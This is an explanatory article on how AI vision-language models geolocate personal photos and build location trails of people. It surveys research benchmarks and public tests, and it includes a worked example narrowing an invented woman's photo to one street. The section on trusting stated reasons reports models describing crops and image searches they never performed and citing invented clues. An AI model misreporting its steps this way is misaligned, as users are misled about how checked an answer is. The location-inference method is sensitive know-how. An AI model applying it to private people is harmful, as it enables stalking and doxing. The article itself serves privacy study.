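# AI photo geolocation and the tracking of people through their posts

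## What is photo geolocation, and what is a location trail?

Photo geolocation means working out where someone took a photo from what it shows, without any location data in the file. People did this long before computers could. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) recounts how the explorer Frederick Cook offered a photograph as proof that he had climbed Denali in 1906, and how his claim collapsed partly because others traced the picture to a different mountain. AI models now do this for anyone who uploads a picture. A location trail is a series of places, in order of time, worked out this way from many posts by one person.

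Marta, an invented person, posts three pictures in a week. The first shows a café table with a cup and half a croissant. The second shows rooftops and a church tower, seen from a window three or four floors up. The third shows a canal towpath, with the outline of that morning's run drawn over the photo by her running app, along with the distance and start time but no map. She has switched off location on her phone and doesn't tag a place in any of the posts.

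A stranger can learn almost nothing from the café table alone. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016), which describes an early AI system from Google, uses a croissant as its example of a photo that could come from anywhere in the world. The window photo is more useful because an unusual tower may be enough to identify the town, though the stranger still can't tell whether Marta lives there or was visiting a friend. The route is a loop, so she probably set out from wherever she was sleeping, but without a map the loop could lie along many different canals.

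The stranger can learn more by combining all three posts. The tower identifies the town, which has one canal, and the loop fits one stretch of the canal, starting and ending near buildings that would have that view. So the window is probably in Marta's home, and the croissant probably came from somewhere nearby. This is a cross-post inference, meaning one that several posts support only together. It may be wrong, because Marta could have been staying in a rented flat on holiday that week.

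### The terms

A vision-language model (VLM), sometimes called a multimodal model, is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. The best-known chatbots run on VLMs.

Metadata is the data that accompanies a photo or post, such as the time, the camera model and GPS coordinates. A geotag is a location attached to a photo or post. Phones can write one into the photo file automatically, and users can add one by picking a place name when they post.

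An image file contains the pixels that make up the picture and a small block of data fields, in a format called Exif, where the phone records the time and, if the owner allows it, the coordinates. Deleting the coordinates doesn't change the pixels, so Marta's church tower is still in the picture. Some platforms strip the GPS data during upload, which stops people from reading the coordinates in the file, but they can still try to work out the location by looking at the picture or asking a model to look at it. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes editing the picture itself to address this problem. The time of posting often stays visible as well, because the platform displays it beside the photo.

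The error distance is how far the place a model names is from where the photo was taken. Researchers measure it along the Earth's surface and usually report the median, since a few answers on the wrong continent can greatly increase the mean. In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) tested a Stanford system on 5,000 locations from Google Street View, Google's archive of roadside panoramas. The system's median error was 44 km and its mean error was 252 km.

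The remaining terms concern the person as well as the photo. A fix is one estimate of where a person was at one time, with some error. The time matters as much as the place. Even a photo located to the metre makes a poor fix if Marta took it last summer and posted it in November. A location trail is a time-ordered series of fixes for one person. An anchor place is somewhere the person keeps returning to, such as home or work. One anchor place can make a trail dangerous, even if many of the other places in it matter to nobody.

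### How close is close enough?

Researchers commonly score a system by the share of test photos it places within each of five distances of the true location. Haas and colleagues used these bands in 2023, and *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* (2026) still treats them as standard. The labels in the table are the field's own, but the areas and the last column are added here to show what each label means for someone trying to find a person.

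| Error distance | Usual label | Area of the circle | What it gives someone looking for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | Street | About 3 km² | A neighbourhood, small enough to search on foot |
| 25 km | City | About 2,000 km² | A metropolitan area larger than Greater London; which town to look in, but no address |
| 200 km | Region | About 126,000 km² | Nearly the area of England; a hint that the person has moved to another part of the country |
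| 750 km | Country | About 1.8 million km² | Three times the area of France; often enough to tell that the person is abroad |
| 2,500 km | Continent | Over 19 million km² | More than the area of Russia; little use without other information |

The first band, "street", is less precise than its name suggests. In a city with 10,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 1 km holds about 30,000 people. In open country, it may hold one farmhouse. How useful a band is also depends on what the observer already knows. For someone who has left a violent partner and told nobody where she went, even the 25 km band may be dangerous.

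The bands also differ in the kinds of photos they contain. *GeoRouter* (2026), which describes a system that chooses between two methods of locating a picture, shows examples grouped by error. Those within 1 km are mostly famous buildings and landmarks. Local churches, rural buildings and regional landscapes tend to fall in the 25 km and 200 km groups, and open fields and empty seascapes in the two widest. A system can therefore score well in the closest band largely on pictures of landmarks, which reveal little about a private life because so many people visit them. Its score on a window view or a front garden would matter far more to Marta, but the older benchmarks contain few such photos.

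### From matching photos to asking a chatbot

*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008), the first modern attempt to locate photos worldwide, compared a new photo with about 6.5 million geotagged pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The simplest version found the closest match by general visual features and returned that picture's coordinates. Carnegie Mellon University, where Hays and Efros did the work, suggested that people might use such a system to find family photos from a particular trip, or in some forensic work. The method placed roughly 12% of a 237-photo test set within 25 km of their true locations. *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization*, a later chapter by Hays and Efros, reported features that doubled the method's performance. The improved version placed 2.5% of the same photos within 1 km.

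Matching works only if the database contains a similar photo of roughly the right place, and the search slows down as the database grows. Weyand and colleagues treated the task as classification instead. They divided the map into 26,263 cells, smaller where people take more photos, and trained a neural network on 91 million geotagged photos to pick the right cell. The network gives every cell a probability, so its output can show uncertainty. For one picture of a fjord, it split its estimate between Norway and New Zealand.

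On the 237 IM2GPS test photos, PlaNet placed 8.4% within 1 km of where they were taken, 24.5% within 25 km, 37.6% within 200 km, 53.6% within 750 km and 71.3% within 2,500 km. The 1 km figure represents about 20 photos and depends heavily on the test set. Hays and Efros had chosen the IM2GPS photos so that most contained some geographical clue. When Weyand and colleagues ran PlaNet on 2.3 million Flickr photos with almost no filtering, it placed 3.6% within 1 km.

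Specialised systems have kept improving. On Im2GPS3k, a larger successor to the original test set, PlaNet placed 8.5% of photos within 1 km, while several of the systems in *GeoSearch* (2026) place between about 17% and 20%. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data*, note that up to 35% of the photos in that set are impossible to locate, since many show things like food and pets.

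For years, locating photos at this level took a research group. PlaNet's training ran for two and a half months on 200 processor cores. When Haas and colleagues finished their system in 2023, they withheld the trained model because of the risk of misuse. Withholding a model is much less effective now that general VLMs can locate photos. Their developers trained them to handle all sorts of images and text, and the models learned to locate photos in the process. Talreja and colleagues judge that such models, with no special training, roughly match purpose-built systems. For someone like Marta, it probably matters more that many more people can now locate photos than that accuracy has improved since 2016.

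### What skilled people can do

GeoGuessr, an online game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013, drops players into a Street View scene and asks them to mark it on a world map. Good players use road signs and number plates, but also utility poles, soil colour, lane markings and the position of the sun. Talreja and colleagues asked three champion-level players, including the 2025 world champion, to write out their reasoning for 500 scenes. The players cited roadside infrastructure most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. They named the right country 90% to 97% of the time, and the best AI model in the comparison reached 91%.

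This is a learned skill, and most people don't have it. Song and colleagues ran a similar game with about 740,000 registered users and found large gaps between the top and bottom 15% of players. In Canada, the experts scored nearly ten times as high as the beginners. Being well travelled is not enough. Weyand and colleagues compared PlaNet with ten well-travelled people, who could not turn the camera or zoom. The people's median error was 2,321 km, and PlaNet's was 1,132 km.

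Early AI search did not help ordinary users locate photos. Wazzan, MacNeil and Souvenir (2024), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Image Geolocation*, recruited 60 people on a university campus and gave them two minutes per scene. Those with an ordinary search engine averaged 3,189 points out of 5,000, while those with a chatbot-style search engine averaged 2,725. Participants could not search by image, so they had to notice a clue and put it into words themselves. A VLM takes over that step, which beginners find hardest.

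Whether machines now beat the best humans depends on the set-up. PIGEON won all six of its games against a leading professional in 2023. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 rounds from world championship finals, and there the humans did better. The better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of about 70 km, while the best AI agent averaged 4,352 points, or about 207 km. The paper cautions that the conditions were uneven, since the humans had a minute and an interactive map, the agents had up to 40 steps and no map, and taking the better of two guesses raises the human score. The gap between the best humans and the best AI seems small either way, and it matters little here because few people who go looking for Marta will be champion players.

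GeoGuessr is also an imperfect stand-in for personal photos. Its scoring barely registers the distances that matter most for finding someone. The game does not publish its rule, but Mao and colleagues use a formula that players and researchers have worked out:

score = 5,000 × exp(−10d / D)

Here d is the error distance and D is about 14,917 km for the world map. A guess in the right neighbourhood, 1 km off, earns about 4,997 points, while one at the wrong end of the city, 25 km off, earns about 4,917, or 80 fewer.

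The players also use clues that no personal photo contains, such as the look of the Street View car or the quality of its camera. A panorama also shows more of a place than a single photo does. In one version of their system, Haas and colleagues cut the median error from 131 km to 61 km just by supplying four views of each place instead of one. A social media post often has only one photo, which may show little of the surroundings.

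### The observer

Marta's risk depends on who is trying to track her. The police can demand records from a platform, and the platform itself may hold her phone's location. From here on, the observer is a person with no special skill who sees only what Marta posts publicly and uses widely available AI tools.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has only public images without geotags and knows nothing else about the target. The attacker is comfortable with technology but is not an expert in geolocation. The paper defines a non-expert as an ordinary internet user with less than six months' practice at geolocation. Most of the models tested located photos better than a group of 268 non-experts did. Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who has a shared photo, a general AI model and public maps, but no IP addresses or account data.

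Both groups have everyday posts in mind. Luo and colleagues mention a morning coffee photo that reveals a routine, and a selfie of a new haircut that shows a house number in the background.

Assuming that the observer starts with no information about Marta understates her risk. A former partner may already know her town, her employer or the breed of her dog, and any of those narrows the search before they look at the first photo. For this reason, Luo and colleagues treat their scenario as a baseline and expect the leak to be worse when the attacker has outside knowledge.

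## How does a model work out where a photo was taken?

When the observer uploads one of Marta's photos to a chatbot, the reply usually names a place and gives reasons. The reasons tend to follow four stages: picking out details that differ from place to place, recalling where such details occur, narrowing the location from a country to a district, and checking the remaining candidates against the photo. Nobody programmed these stages. The model writes its reasons the way it writes any other text, so they may not describe how it reached the answer.

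Human experts work in much the same order. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, worked out where a picture of a road was taken. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or Galicia, the Spanish region next to it. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. How useful a clue is depends on which places are still possible. The eucalyptus could not separate the two countries because it grows on both sides of the border.

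### One photo, clue by clue

Suppose Marta posts a photo of her new bicycle leaning against a garden wall. Behind it are two parked cars, a row of houses, a wheelie bin and part of a street sign.

| Clue | What it rules out | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars have the steering wheel on the right | Nearly all of mainland Europe and the Americas | Britain, Ireland, Japan, Australia, India and other countries that drive on the left |
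| One car shows a white front plate, the other a yellow rear plate | Ireland, Japan and most of the others | Britain and a few places such as Hong Kong |
| Terraced houses of dark sandstone with slate roofs | Hong Kong, and probably south-east England, where brick is more common | Mostly towns in and around the Pennine hills of northern England |
| The bin has a brown lid and half of a council's crest | Neighbouring districts with different bins | One council's district |
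| The street sign ends in "field Terrace" | Almost every street in the district | Three streets |
| The road climbs steeply | Two of the three, which are flat | One street |

The clues differ in strength. The number plates all but rule out most countries. The sandstone is weaker evidence, since parts of Wales and Scotland have similar terraces. A bare tree in the background would indicate the season but reveal little about the place. Clues can also conflict. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rural American house with British-style decorations, which can lead a model to look in Europe.

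The last two rows require a list of streets and a way to tell which ones slope. A model without web access has to rely on what it learned in training, and it may have learned nothing about an ordinary terrace.

### The clues that models cite

Luo and colleagues catalogued the clues in 596 answers from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the photos showed homes or their immediate surroundings, and all the answers named the right metropolitan area. Another model, o4-mini, read the clues and built a list of categories, merging any that overlapped. The list stopped changing after 552 answers, when it had 102 categories.

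The ten most used clues were regional visual styles, architecture, vegetation, licence-plate patterns, the text on street signs, house numbers, lighting, road layout, the text on traffic-regulation signs, and bins and other waste fixtures. Someone checking a photo before posting it might think of the house number and the street sign, but would be less likely to think of the vegetation or the bins, and would find it hard to remove the lighting.

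Luo and colleagues included only answers that were roughly right, so the list can't show which clues tend to mislead. Most of the photos came from California, and different clues may matter in Marta's town. The list also records what the models wrote, which is weaker evidence than showing that a clue changed the answer.

To test more directly how individual clues affected o3's answers, Luo and colleagues covered them and asked again. Given a photo of a church in Suzhou, China, with a distinctive steel cross, o3 named the exact building. With the cross covered, it named only the city, citing the skyline and a broad stretch of water. With the main clue covered in a photo from Cleveland, Ohio, o3 still found the right spot from the waterfront and the railway tracks.

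Cropping often fails for the same reason. If Marta cuts the street sign out of her bicycle photo, the bin still points to the district. If she cuts out the bin too, the houses and number plates still point to a fairly small part of England. Each cut makes the answer less precise, but the clues overlap so much that those left usually still narrow down the location a good deal.

A partly hidden clue can mislead a model more than a missing one. When Luo and colleagues added visual noise to a photo showing two street names, o3 misread "Edgewood" and "Norwood" as "Englewood" and "Dogwood" and guessed the wrong location. With more noise, it could not read the signs at all, so it used other details and its accuracy partly recovered.

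### What reasoning before answering adds

A language model writes its reply piece by piece, and what it has already written affects what comes next. If it names the place first, the reasons it gives afterwards can't influence that choice. Luo and colleagues tested four models without built-in reasoning by asking each to analyse the clues before giving an address.

When the models wrote out the clues, the share of answers within 564 metres of the true position rose by an average of 4.9 percentage points on photos they had already given a location for. Writing out the clues seems to help mainly by preventing very large errors. GPT-4.1's median error fell only from 7.3 km to 6.5 km, but its mean error fell from 41.6 km to 17.8 km. For Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, the mean fell from 343 km to 28 km.

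Developers can also train a model to reason about places. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Recognition through Reasoning*, started with a small, freely available model that named the right city for 37% of about 12,000 social media photos. Training it to imitate worked examples raised this to 46%. Training it by trial and error raised it to 53%, with rewards for getting the location right, judging whether a photo was locatable, and citing only things visible in it. A version rewarded only for the location reached 50%, so most of the improvement did not depend on rewarding the reasoning.

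Longer reasoning doesn't always help a model locate a photo. *Locatability-Guided Adaptive Reasoning for Image Geo-Localization with Vision-Language Models* argues that applying the same depth of reasoning to every photo leads to more invented details and less accurate answers. This seems plausible, since a photo of an empty field has few clues, and a model that has to keep writing may start making them up. The paper's system learns to save longer reasoning for photos with subtle clues.

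Li and colleagues note that many European cities share Mediterranean-style buildings, EU flags and signs in English, so a model can reason correctly from these clues and still narrow the location only to a broad region. To identify the street, it needs something more specific, such as a legible name, a memory of the place or a search.

### What zoom and web search add

Zooming helps because the most specific clues are often small. The Czech news site Centrum.cz mentions two from tests by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat: an address on letterboxes in the corner of a picture, and part of a company name on a passer-by's high-visibility vest. Luo and colleagues describe a photo that showed the surroundings mainly as a reflection in the curved sensor of a self-driving car. The model o3 identified Century City, a district of Los Angeles, from the shapes of the reflected towers.

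Web search lets a model look up text it has read in a photo and compare candidate locations. The benefit varies widely between tests. *Where on Earth* (2025) reports an average relative gain of 6.5% on street-level questions, which would raise a score of 40% to 42.6%. When Luo and colleagues tested o3 on 50 Street View images from across the United States, tools raised the number it placed within 564 metres from 8 to 17 and cut its median error from 6.4 km to 1.1 km.

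They also gave o3 a second try at about 30 photos, with zoom and search, and the median error fell from 64 km to 27 km. That result deserves less weight because they had picked photos o3 had already failed on, and it would probably have done better on some of them in any second attempt. Neither test separates the effect of zoom from that of search.

An agent is a program in which a model chooses its own tools and uses them over several steps. Zhang and colleagues built one, called GEO-Detective, to measure the privacy risk. It judges how much a photo reveals about its location, picks tools accordingly, combines their results, and tries again if the answer looks incomplete. One tool searches the web for similar-looking images.

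The paper's summary gives a gain of over 11.1% at country level and about 5.2% at finer levels. These are percentage points, but they match only selected results. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, gained 11.1 points on photos rated difficult when it used image search without the rest of the agent, naming the right country for 31.2% of them, up from 20.1%. With the full agent, o3 also gained 11.1 points, but on a set of only 18 photos. The 5.2 matches o3's gain in naming the city for the easiest photos.

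The main test used 1,000 photos from Flickr. Adding up the results for all of them gives a more modest picture:

| Model and task | Model alone | With GEO-Detective | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, right country | 51.7% | 53.8% | +2.1 points |
| o3, right city | 28.3% | 30.1% | +1.8 points |
| GPT-4o, right country | 45.3% | 42.4% | −2.9 points |
| GPT-4o, right city | 25.4% | 22.3% | −3.1 points |

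The agent helped o3 slightly and made GPT-4o worse. It did better on hard photos. With o3, it raised country-level accuracy by 4.6 points on photos rated difficult but lowered it by 2.4 points on those rated moderate. Image search can lower accuracy when it finds a similar-looking place elsewhere. Used alone with o3 on the moderate photos, it cut the share of correct countries from 60.1% to 50.9%.

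The agent also made o3 guess more often. On the 349 difficult photos, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 45.8% to 22.6%, so about 80 more photos got an answer, but the number with the right country rose by only 16. An observer using such a system would get more places to look, and many of the extra ones would be wrong.

Another reason to be careful in applying these results to Marta is that photos that have been on Flickr for years may turn up in an image search with their original captions, while a photo she posted this morning probably won't. On the other hand, all these measurements come from models available in 2025. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations*, report big improvements in Bellingcat's tests of October 2026, though they still consider human investigators essential. Better models may gain more from tools, or need them less.

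### Recognising a place or working it out

A model may recognise a place because its training data contained many pictures of it, much as most people recognise the Eiffel Tower. It may also locate a place it has not memorised by using features that the whole area shares. If models could only recognise famous places, Marta could post most of her photos without much worry. Alan Ritter, one of the researchers behind the GeoRC benchmark, and his colleagues found that an early version of GPT-4 that could read images could do much more than recognise a city or a famous monument. Ritter told Georgia Tech that OpenAI had said the model could do little more than that.

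It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it recognised a place or reasoned from clues in the photo. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* describes giving three chatbots a picture of the Strand, a well-known London street, and one of a nearly empty road in Russia. All three named the Strand, but they could only name the country for the Russian road. They could have recognised the Strand, or they could have worked it out, since a busy London street offers far more clues than an empty road.

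Changing the photo gives better evidence. In the Suzhou example, o3 gave the exact location only when the cross was in the photo, which suggests that it either recognised the church or could identify it from that one feature. Without the cross, o3 still identified the city, so it must have based that on something else. Luo and colleagues saw this pattern several times, but they report individual cases and don't give a rate.

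Mistakes on new photos also suggest how models work out a location. Bellingcat tested models on pictures it had never published, including one of a beachfront hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, most of the older models got the country right and the town wrong. Many named Scheveningen, a larger Dutch resort, based on the Ferris wheel. A model that recognised the hotel would have named Noordwijk. These models seem to have worked out the country and then matched the wheel to a more familiar resort.

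A correct answer on a new photo doesn't prove that the model reasoned, though, because its training data may include other pictures of the same street. In many cases, the model probably recognises the general look of a region and then reasons about the details. An unremarkable street gives Marta only partial protection, because a model that wasn't trained on pictures of it may still get the town right, and a search may then find the street.

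### Can the stated reasons be trusted?

Luo and colleagues had three people read a sample of models' answers, and 98% of the answers were judged to contain reasoning from visual clues. This doesn't show that the clues led the models to the locations they gave, or even that the clues were in the photos.

GeoRC, prepared for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tests the reasons given for a location as well as the location itself. It compares 800 explanations written by the champion players with those of GPT-5 and of Gemini, Llama and Qwen models. The best model came close to the players in accuracy, but Georgia Tech reports a much wider gap in the explanations. The players explained clearly how they had reached each answer, while the models were vague or gave no usable reasons.

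When experts audited the models' explanations, they found many features that were suspicious or invented. James Hays, a co-author of both IM2GPS and GeoRC, points out that the invented features often fit the correct answer. He believes that the models recognise a country such as Italy from many features at once, and only then look for supporting evidence, some of which is not in the picture. This is his interpretation, but it would explain the pattern, because a model that based its answer on invented features should be wrong more often.

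Models' responses also describe steps that never happened. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes responses that mentioned cropping a photo and then confidently gave details that nobody could see even after zooming in. Other responses referred to image searches that the model had not run, which was very common among the Gemini models. These false reports are particularly misleading because they make a guess look checked.

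A model's answer may come from information outside the photo. Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, had to switch off ChatGPT's memory to stop o3 from using details from his earlier conversations. Anyone who tests a chatbot on their own holiday pictures could be misled by this.

Training for accuracy alone may not stop a model from citing things that aren't in the photo. When Li and colleagues dropped the reward for citing only visible things, their model's city accuracy fell by just 1.5 points, so a model can become good at naming places even when it isn't rewarded for giving reasons that match the photo.

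This matters to anyone who acts on the explanation. Marta might ask a chatbot how it located her bicycle photo, be told that the street sign gave it away, and repost the picture with the sign cropped out, even though the houses and the bin were enough to locate it. A journalist verifying a war photo can check whether each clue the model cited is in the picture, but a real clue may fit a dozen other towns equally well, so she still has to compare the photo with maps or other pictures of the place the model named.

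## How accurately can models locate street scenes and personal photos?

Anyone who knows where a photo was taken can check a model's guess, even though its stated reasons may be made up. Researchers have tested models on many photo collections, and the results depend at least as much on the photos as on the model. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 placed 61% of the photos in one collection within 1 km of the correct location, but only 11.6% of those in another within 100 km.

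Results also go out of date quickly. Scores from the models of 2024 and 2025 still help to show which photos are hard to locate, but what an observer can do today depends on the models of late 2026.

### Street scenes before o3

*Mission: Impossible* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) compared GPT-4o with another general vision-language model, two specialised academic systems and GeoSpy, a commercial location service. The researchers found that many photos in the usual test sets had few clues or misleading ones, so they collected 50,000 new photos from around the world and kept 20,000 for testing. They filtered out indoor scenes, so the collection has nothing like a picture of Marta's kitchen.

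GPT-4o placed between 20.7% and 23.2% of photos within 1 km, depending on the wording of the prompt, and between 42% and 46% within 25 km. GeoSpy placed 25.0% within 1 km and 53.2% within 25 km, while the academic systems placed only 10% to 12% within 1 km. Liu and colleagues then trained their own model for the task, Ethan, which placed 28.7% within 1 km and 59.2% within 25 km. They describe the accuracy of the general models as often low in absolute terms. GPT-4o, for instance, mistook a Brazilian rainforest for one in the Philippines.

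The mean error reported for Ethan, 499 km, is too high to be consistent with the report that it placed 91.4% of photos within 200 km and 99.3% within 2,500 km. Even if every answer had landed at the far edge of its distance band, and the last 0.7% on the opposite side of the Earth, the mean would be only about 340 km. Either the figures come from different photos or one of them is wrong, so the ranking of the systems is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

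Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, tested 16 models in February 2025 on 1,602 images from Google Street View. They chose a random point within 10 km of each city and a random direction, so an image might show a junction full of signs or just a hedge. Four of the 16 models had median errors below 300 km, a result described as "many" in the paper's summary. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest median error, at 183 km, and named the right country for 85% of the images and the right city for 14%. With that accuracy, a stranger could learn roughly which part of a country Marta was in. Eight volunteers with little or no GeoGuessr experience, including some of the researchers, had a median error of 3,737 km.

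Jay and colleagues also let some models turn the camera, which someone looking at a single posted photo can't do. By the fifth guess, the mean error had fallen by 28% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Results from Google Lens, Google's image search tool, seemed to make GPT-4o much less accurate. Its median error rose from 197 km to 368 km, and the share of guesses that named the right country fell from 80% to under 4%. These two changes are hard to reconcile, since a guess 368 km off is often still in the right country. Part of the drop may come from how the system recorded the answers, so it's weak evidence against image search.

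### The public tests of 2025

Photo geolocation became a popular pastime in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. The heise online article *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* describes users who uploaded menus and selfies and apparently got the right location very often. The site's own attempts with o4-mini were only partly successful. People are more likely to post successes than failures, so these posts give little idea of the error rate.

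Willison (2025) described one of the more careful public trials, in which the image file contained false GPS coordinates. The model identified the mismatch between the coordinates, which pointed to suburban Bangkok, and the picture, which showed coffee country in the Andes, and it disregarded the coordinates. Willison also quoted Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, who found the models dramatically better than in 2023. Higgins compared the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one, which does the same job faster but still leaves someone to check the result.

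Bellingcat ran a more systematic test that June. It gave 20 models 25 unpublished holiday photos taken by its staff, and used Google Lens for comparison. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside. Bellingcat scored each answer out of ten, with full marks for naming the right neighbourhood, trail or landmark. Its August follow-up, *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the clear winner in June and that Google Lens beat most of the other models. The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes that the few ChatGPT models that beat Google Lens did not beat it by much.

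The August round tested 24 models on 20 of the photos, because Bellingcat had published the other five in the meantime. Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries in text, came first. GPT-5 did much worse than o4-mini-high. For a city street with skyscrapers behind it, o4-mini-high had named the street, while GPT-5's Thinking mode named the wrong country. For the Noordwijk hotel, GPT-5's Thinking and Pro modes chose a beach in France, and only AI Mode got the town right. By then OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high, the best model in the June test, from ChatGPT.

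Twenty photos are too few to rank models with similar scores, since one lucky guess can change the order. Still, the two rounds show that a newer model can be worse at locating photos than the one it replaces.

### Where the 61% comes from

The tests so far used street scenes and holiday photos. Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four datasets, including GPTGeoChat, whose images resemble social media posts and so sound much closer to what Marta shares. GPT-4.1, the best of the 25, placed 61% of the GPTGeoChat images within 1 km of their true location.

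| Dataset | What it contains | GPT-4.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| GPTGeoChat | Curated images that resemble social media posts | 61.0% within 1 km |
| IM2GPS | 237 Flickr photos | 23.2% within 1 km |
| Im2GPS3k | 3,000 Flickr photos | 19.1% within 1 km |
| OSV5 | 500 street views from around the world, including rural areas | 11.6% within 100 km |

GPTGeoChat's images are easier to locate than an ordinary person's posts. About 85% contain text, and a legible shop name can be enough to find a street. About half come from the United States. Grainge and colleagues also seem to have used only about 100 of the 1,000 images, since all 25 models' scores are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with the full set. With 100 photos, chance alone could move a score of 61% by nine or ten points either way, so GPT-4.1's 61% doesn't show that it is better than the two models that scored 60%.

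The results don't quite support Grainge and colleagues' conclusion that current models are better at locating settings centred on people than places in general. The social media images differ from the street views in their text, their selection and their share of American scenes, and any of these could explain the gap in accuracy. The Flickr photos are also personal pictures, and GPT-4.1 placed only about a fifth of them within 1 km.

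The street-view result is also low compared with other tests. GPT-4o placed 6.2% of the OSV5 images within 100 km, whereas its median error in the test by Jay and colleagues was 216 km. That test used only images taken in or near cities of at least 50,000 people, while OSV5 includes much more countryside. This probably explains part of the difference, but the difference seems too large for this to be the only cause.

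### Photos of people and their homes

Luo and colleagues built a dataset, DoxBench, that more closely resembles the photos that could expose someone's address. They took its 500 pictures themselves on iPhones in and around six Californian cities, including San Francisco, Los Angeles and San Diego. They shot some from a car and others on foot, and posed in more than 100 pictures. The phones recorded the true coordinates. Because the pictures were new, no model could have seen them in training.

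The photos cover four situations:

- a recognisable person in a public place
- a home, or the area right next to it, with no recognisable person
- a recognisable person at home
- a reflection in something like a car body or a window, which the researchers included because of a stalking case in Japan

Luo and colleagues asked 13 models for the address, without using any special technique to get it, and gave the same task to 268 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. An answer counted as precise if it fell within 564 metres (1,850 feet) of the right spot, the distance that California's privacy law uses to define precise geolocation. A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, so a precise answer may still leave hundreds of possible homes.

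| Who answered | Gave a usable address | Median error, answered photos only | Within 564 m, all photos | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% | 17.0 bits |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% | 16.3 bits |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% | 16.3 bits |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.5% | 6.1 km | 13.8% | 16.5 bits |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 30.9 km | 7.5% | 12.2 bits |
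| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% | 3.9 bits |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% | 13.1 bits |

The best models found the right square kilometre about three times as often as the people, but they missed it for at least four photos in five. An observer willing to check three places would gain a little, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reached 22.0% when Luo and colleagues let the models offer three addresses instead of one.

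The median errors leave out every photo for which a model gave no usable address, so a model that often refuses can look very accurate. GPT-4o's median error was 0.4 km, a tenth of GPT-5's, but GPT-4o answered only 13% of the time, probably for the easiest photos. Over the whole collection, it was precise no more often than the people were. The column for all photos is fairer because it counts a missing answer as a miss.

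The photos that would do the most harm if located were also the hardest to locate. On average, the share of precise answers was about 11 percentage points lower for homes with nobody recognisable than for people in public places, and almost 3 points lower still when a recognisable person was at home. A face probably hides much of the background, and a front garden offers fewer clues than a shopping street. For reflections, the share was only 3.5%. A selfie on Marta's doorstep is less likely to give away its location than one outside a café, but it would do much more harm if it did.

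The comparison with people probably makes the models look better than they are, because someone doing small paid jobs has little reason to spend an hour on one photo, while a former partner might spend days. The choice of California may also make them look better. *From Pixels to Places* (2025), a test of ten models, found that they tend to do better in North America, Western Europe and California than in places with less coverage. It also found that success depends mainly on whether the photo shows a city, the outdoors, a street-level view or a landmark. The same models might do worse on homes in a small Polish town.

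GPT-5 did better than o4-mini on these photos: 17.4% of its answers were precise, compared with 12.1% for o4-mini. Bellingcat, however, had found GPT-5 worse than o4-mini-high. The two tests used different photos and settings, and in Luo and colleagues' test, o4-mini gave a usable address only about half the time.

### Counting the leak in bits

Neither the median error nor the mean shows how often a model answers, so Luo and colleagues combined all three in a single score. It estimates how much an average photo narrows down where on Earth the photographer was standing:

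information = H + r × log₂(A / (π × m × a))

Here r is the share of photos with a usable answer and A is the Earth's land area, about 149 million km². The median error is m and the mean error is a, both in kilometres. H adds the information in whether the model answers at all, which is at most one bit.

The part in brackets compares the Earth's land area with the area of a typical miss. For GPT-5, m is 4.35 km and a is 11.26 km, so a typical miss covers about 154 km², the area of a circle with a 7 km radius. The Earth's land area is nearly a million times larger. Each bit halves the area left to search, so narrowing all that land down to 154 km² takes about 19.9 bits. Multiplying by 78.4%, the share of photos for which GPT-5 gave a usable answer, reduces this to 15.6 bits. Adding 0.75 for H gives just over 16.3 bits.

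Luo and colleagues multiply every score by 100 to make comparison easier but still call the result bits, so GPT-5's published score of 1,634 represents 16.34 bits. A literal reading of 1,634 bits would be absurd, since fewer than 300 bits would be enough to single out one atom in the observable universe.

The score works reasonably well for comparing models that answer about equally often, but it is less useful for judging the danger to one person. GPT-4o scored only 3.9 bits because it seldom answered. Each address it did give was worth almost 26 bits, more than an address from GPT-5. If Marta's photo is among the few it answered, she is at risk despite the model's low average.

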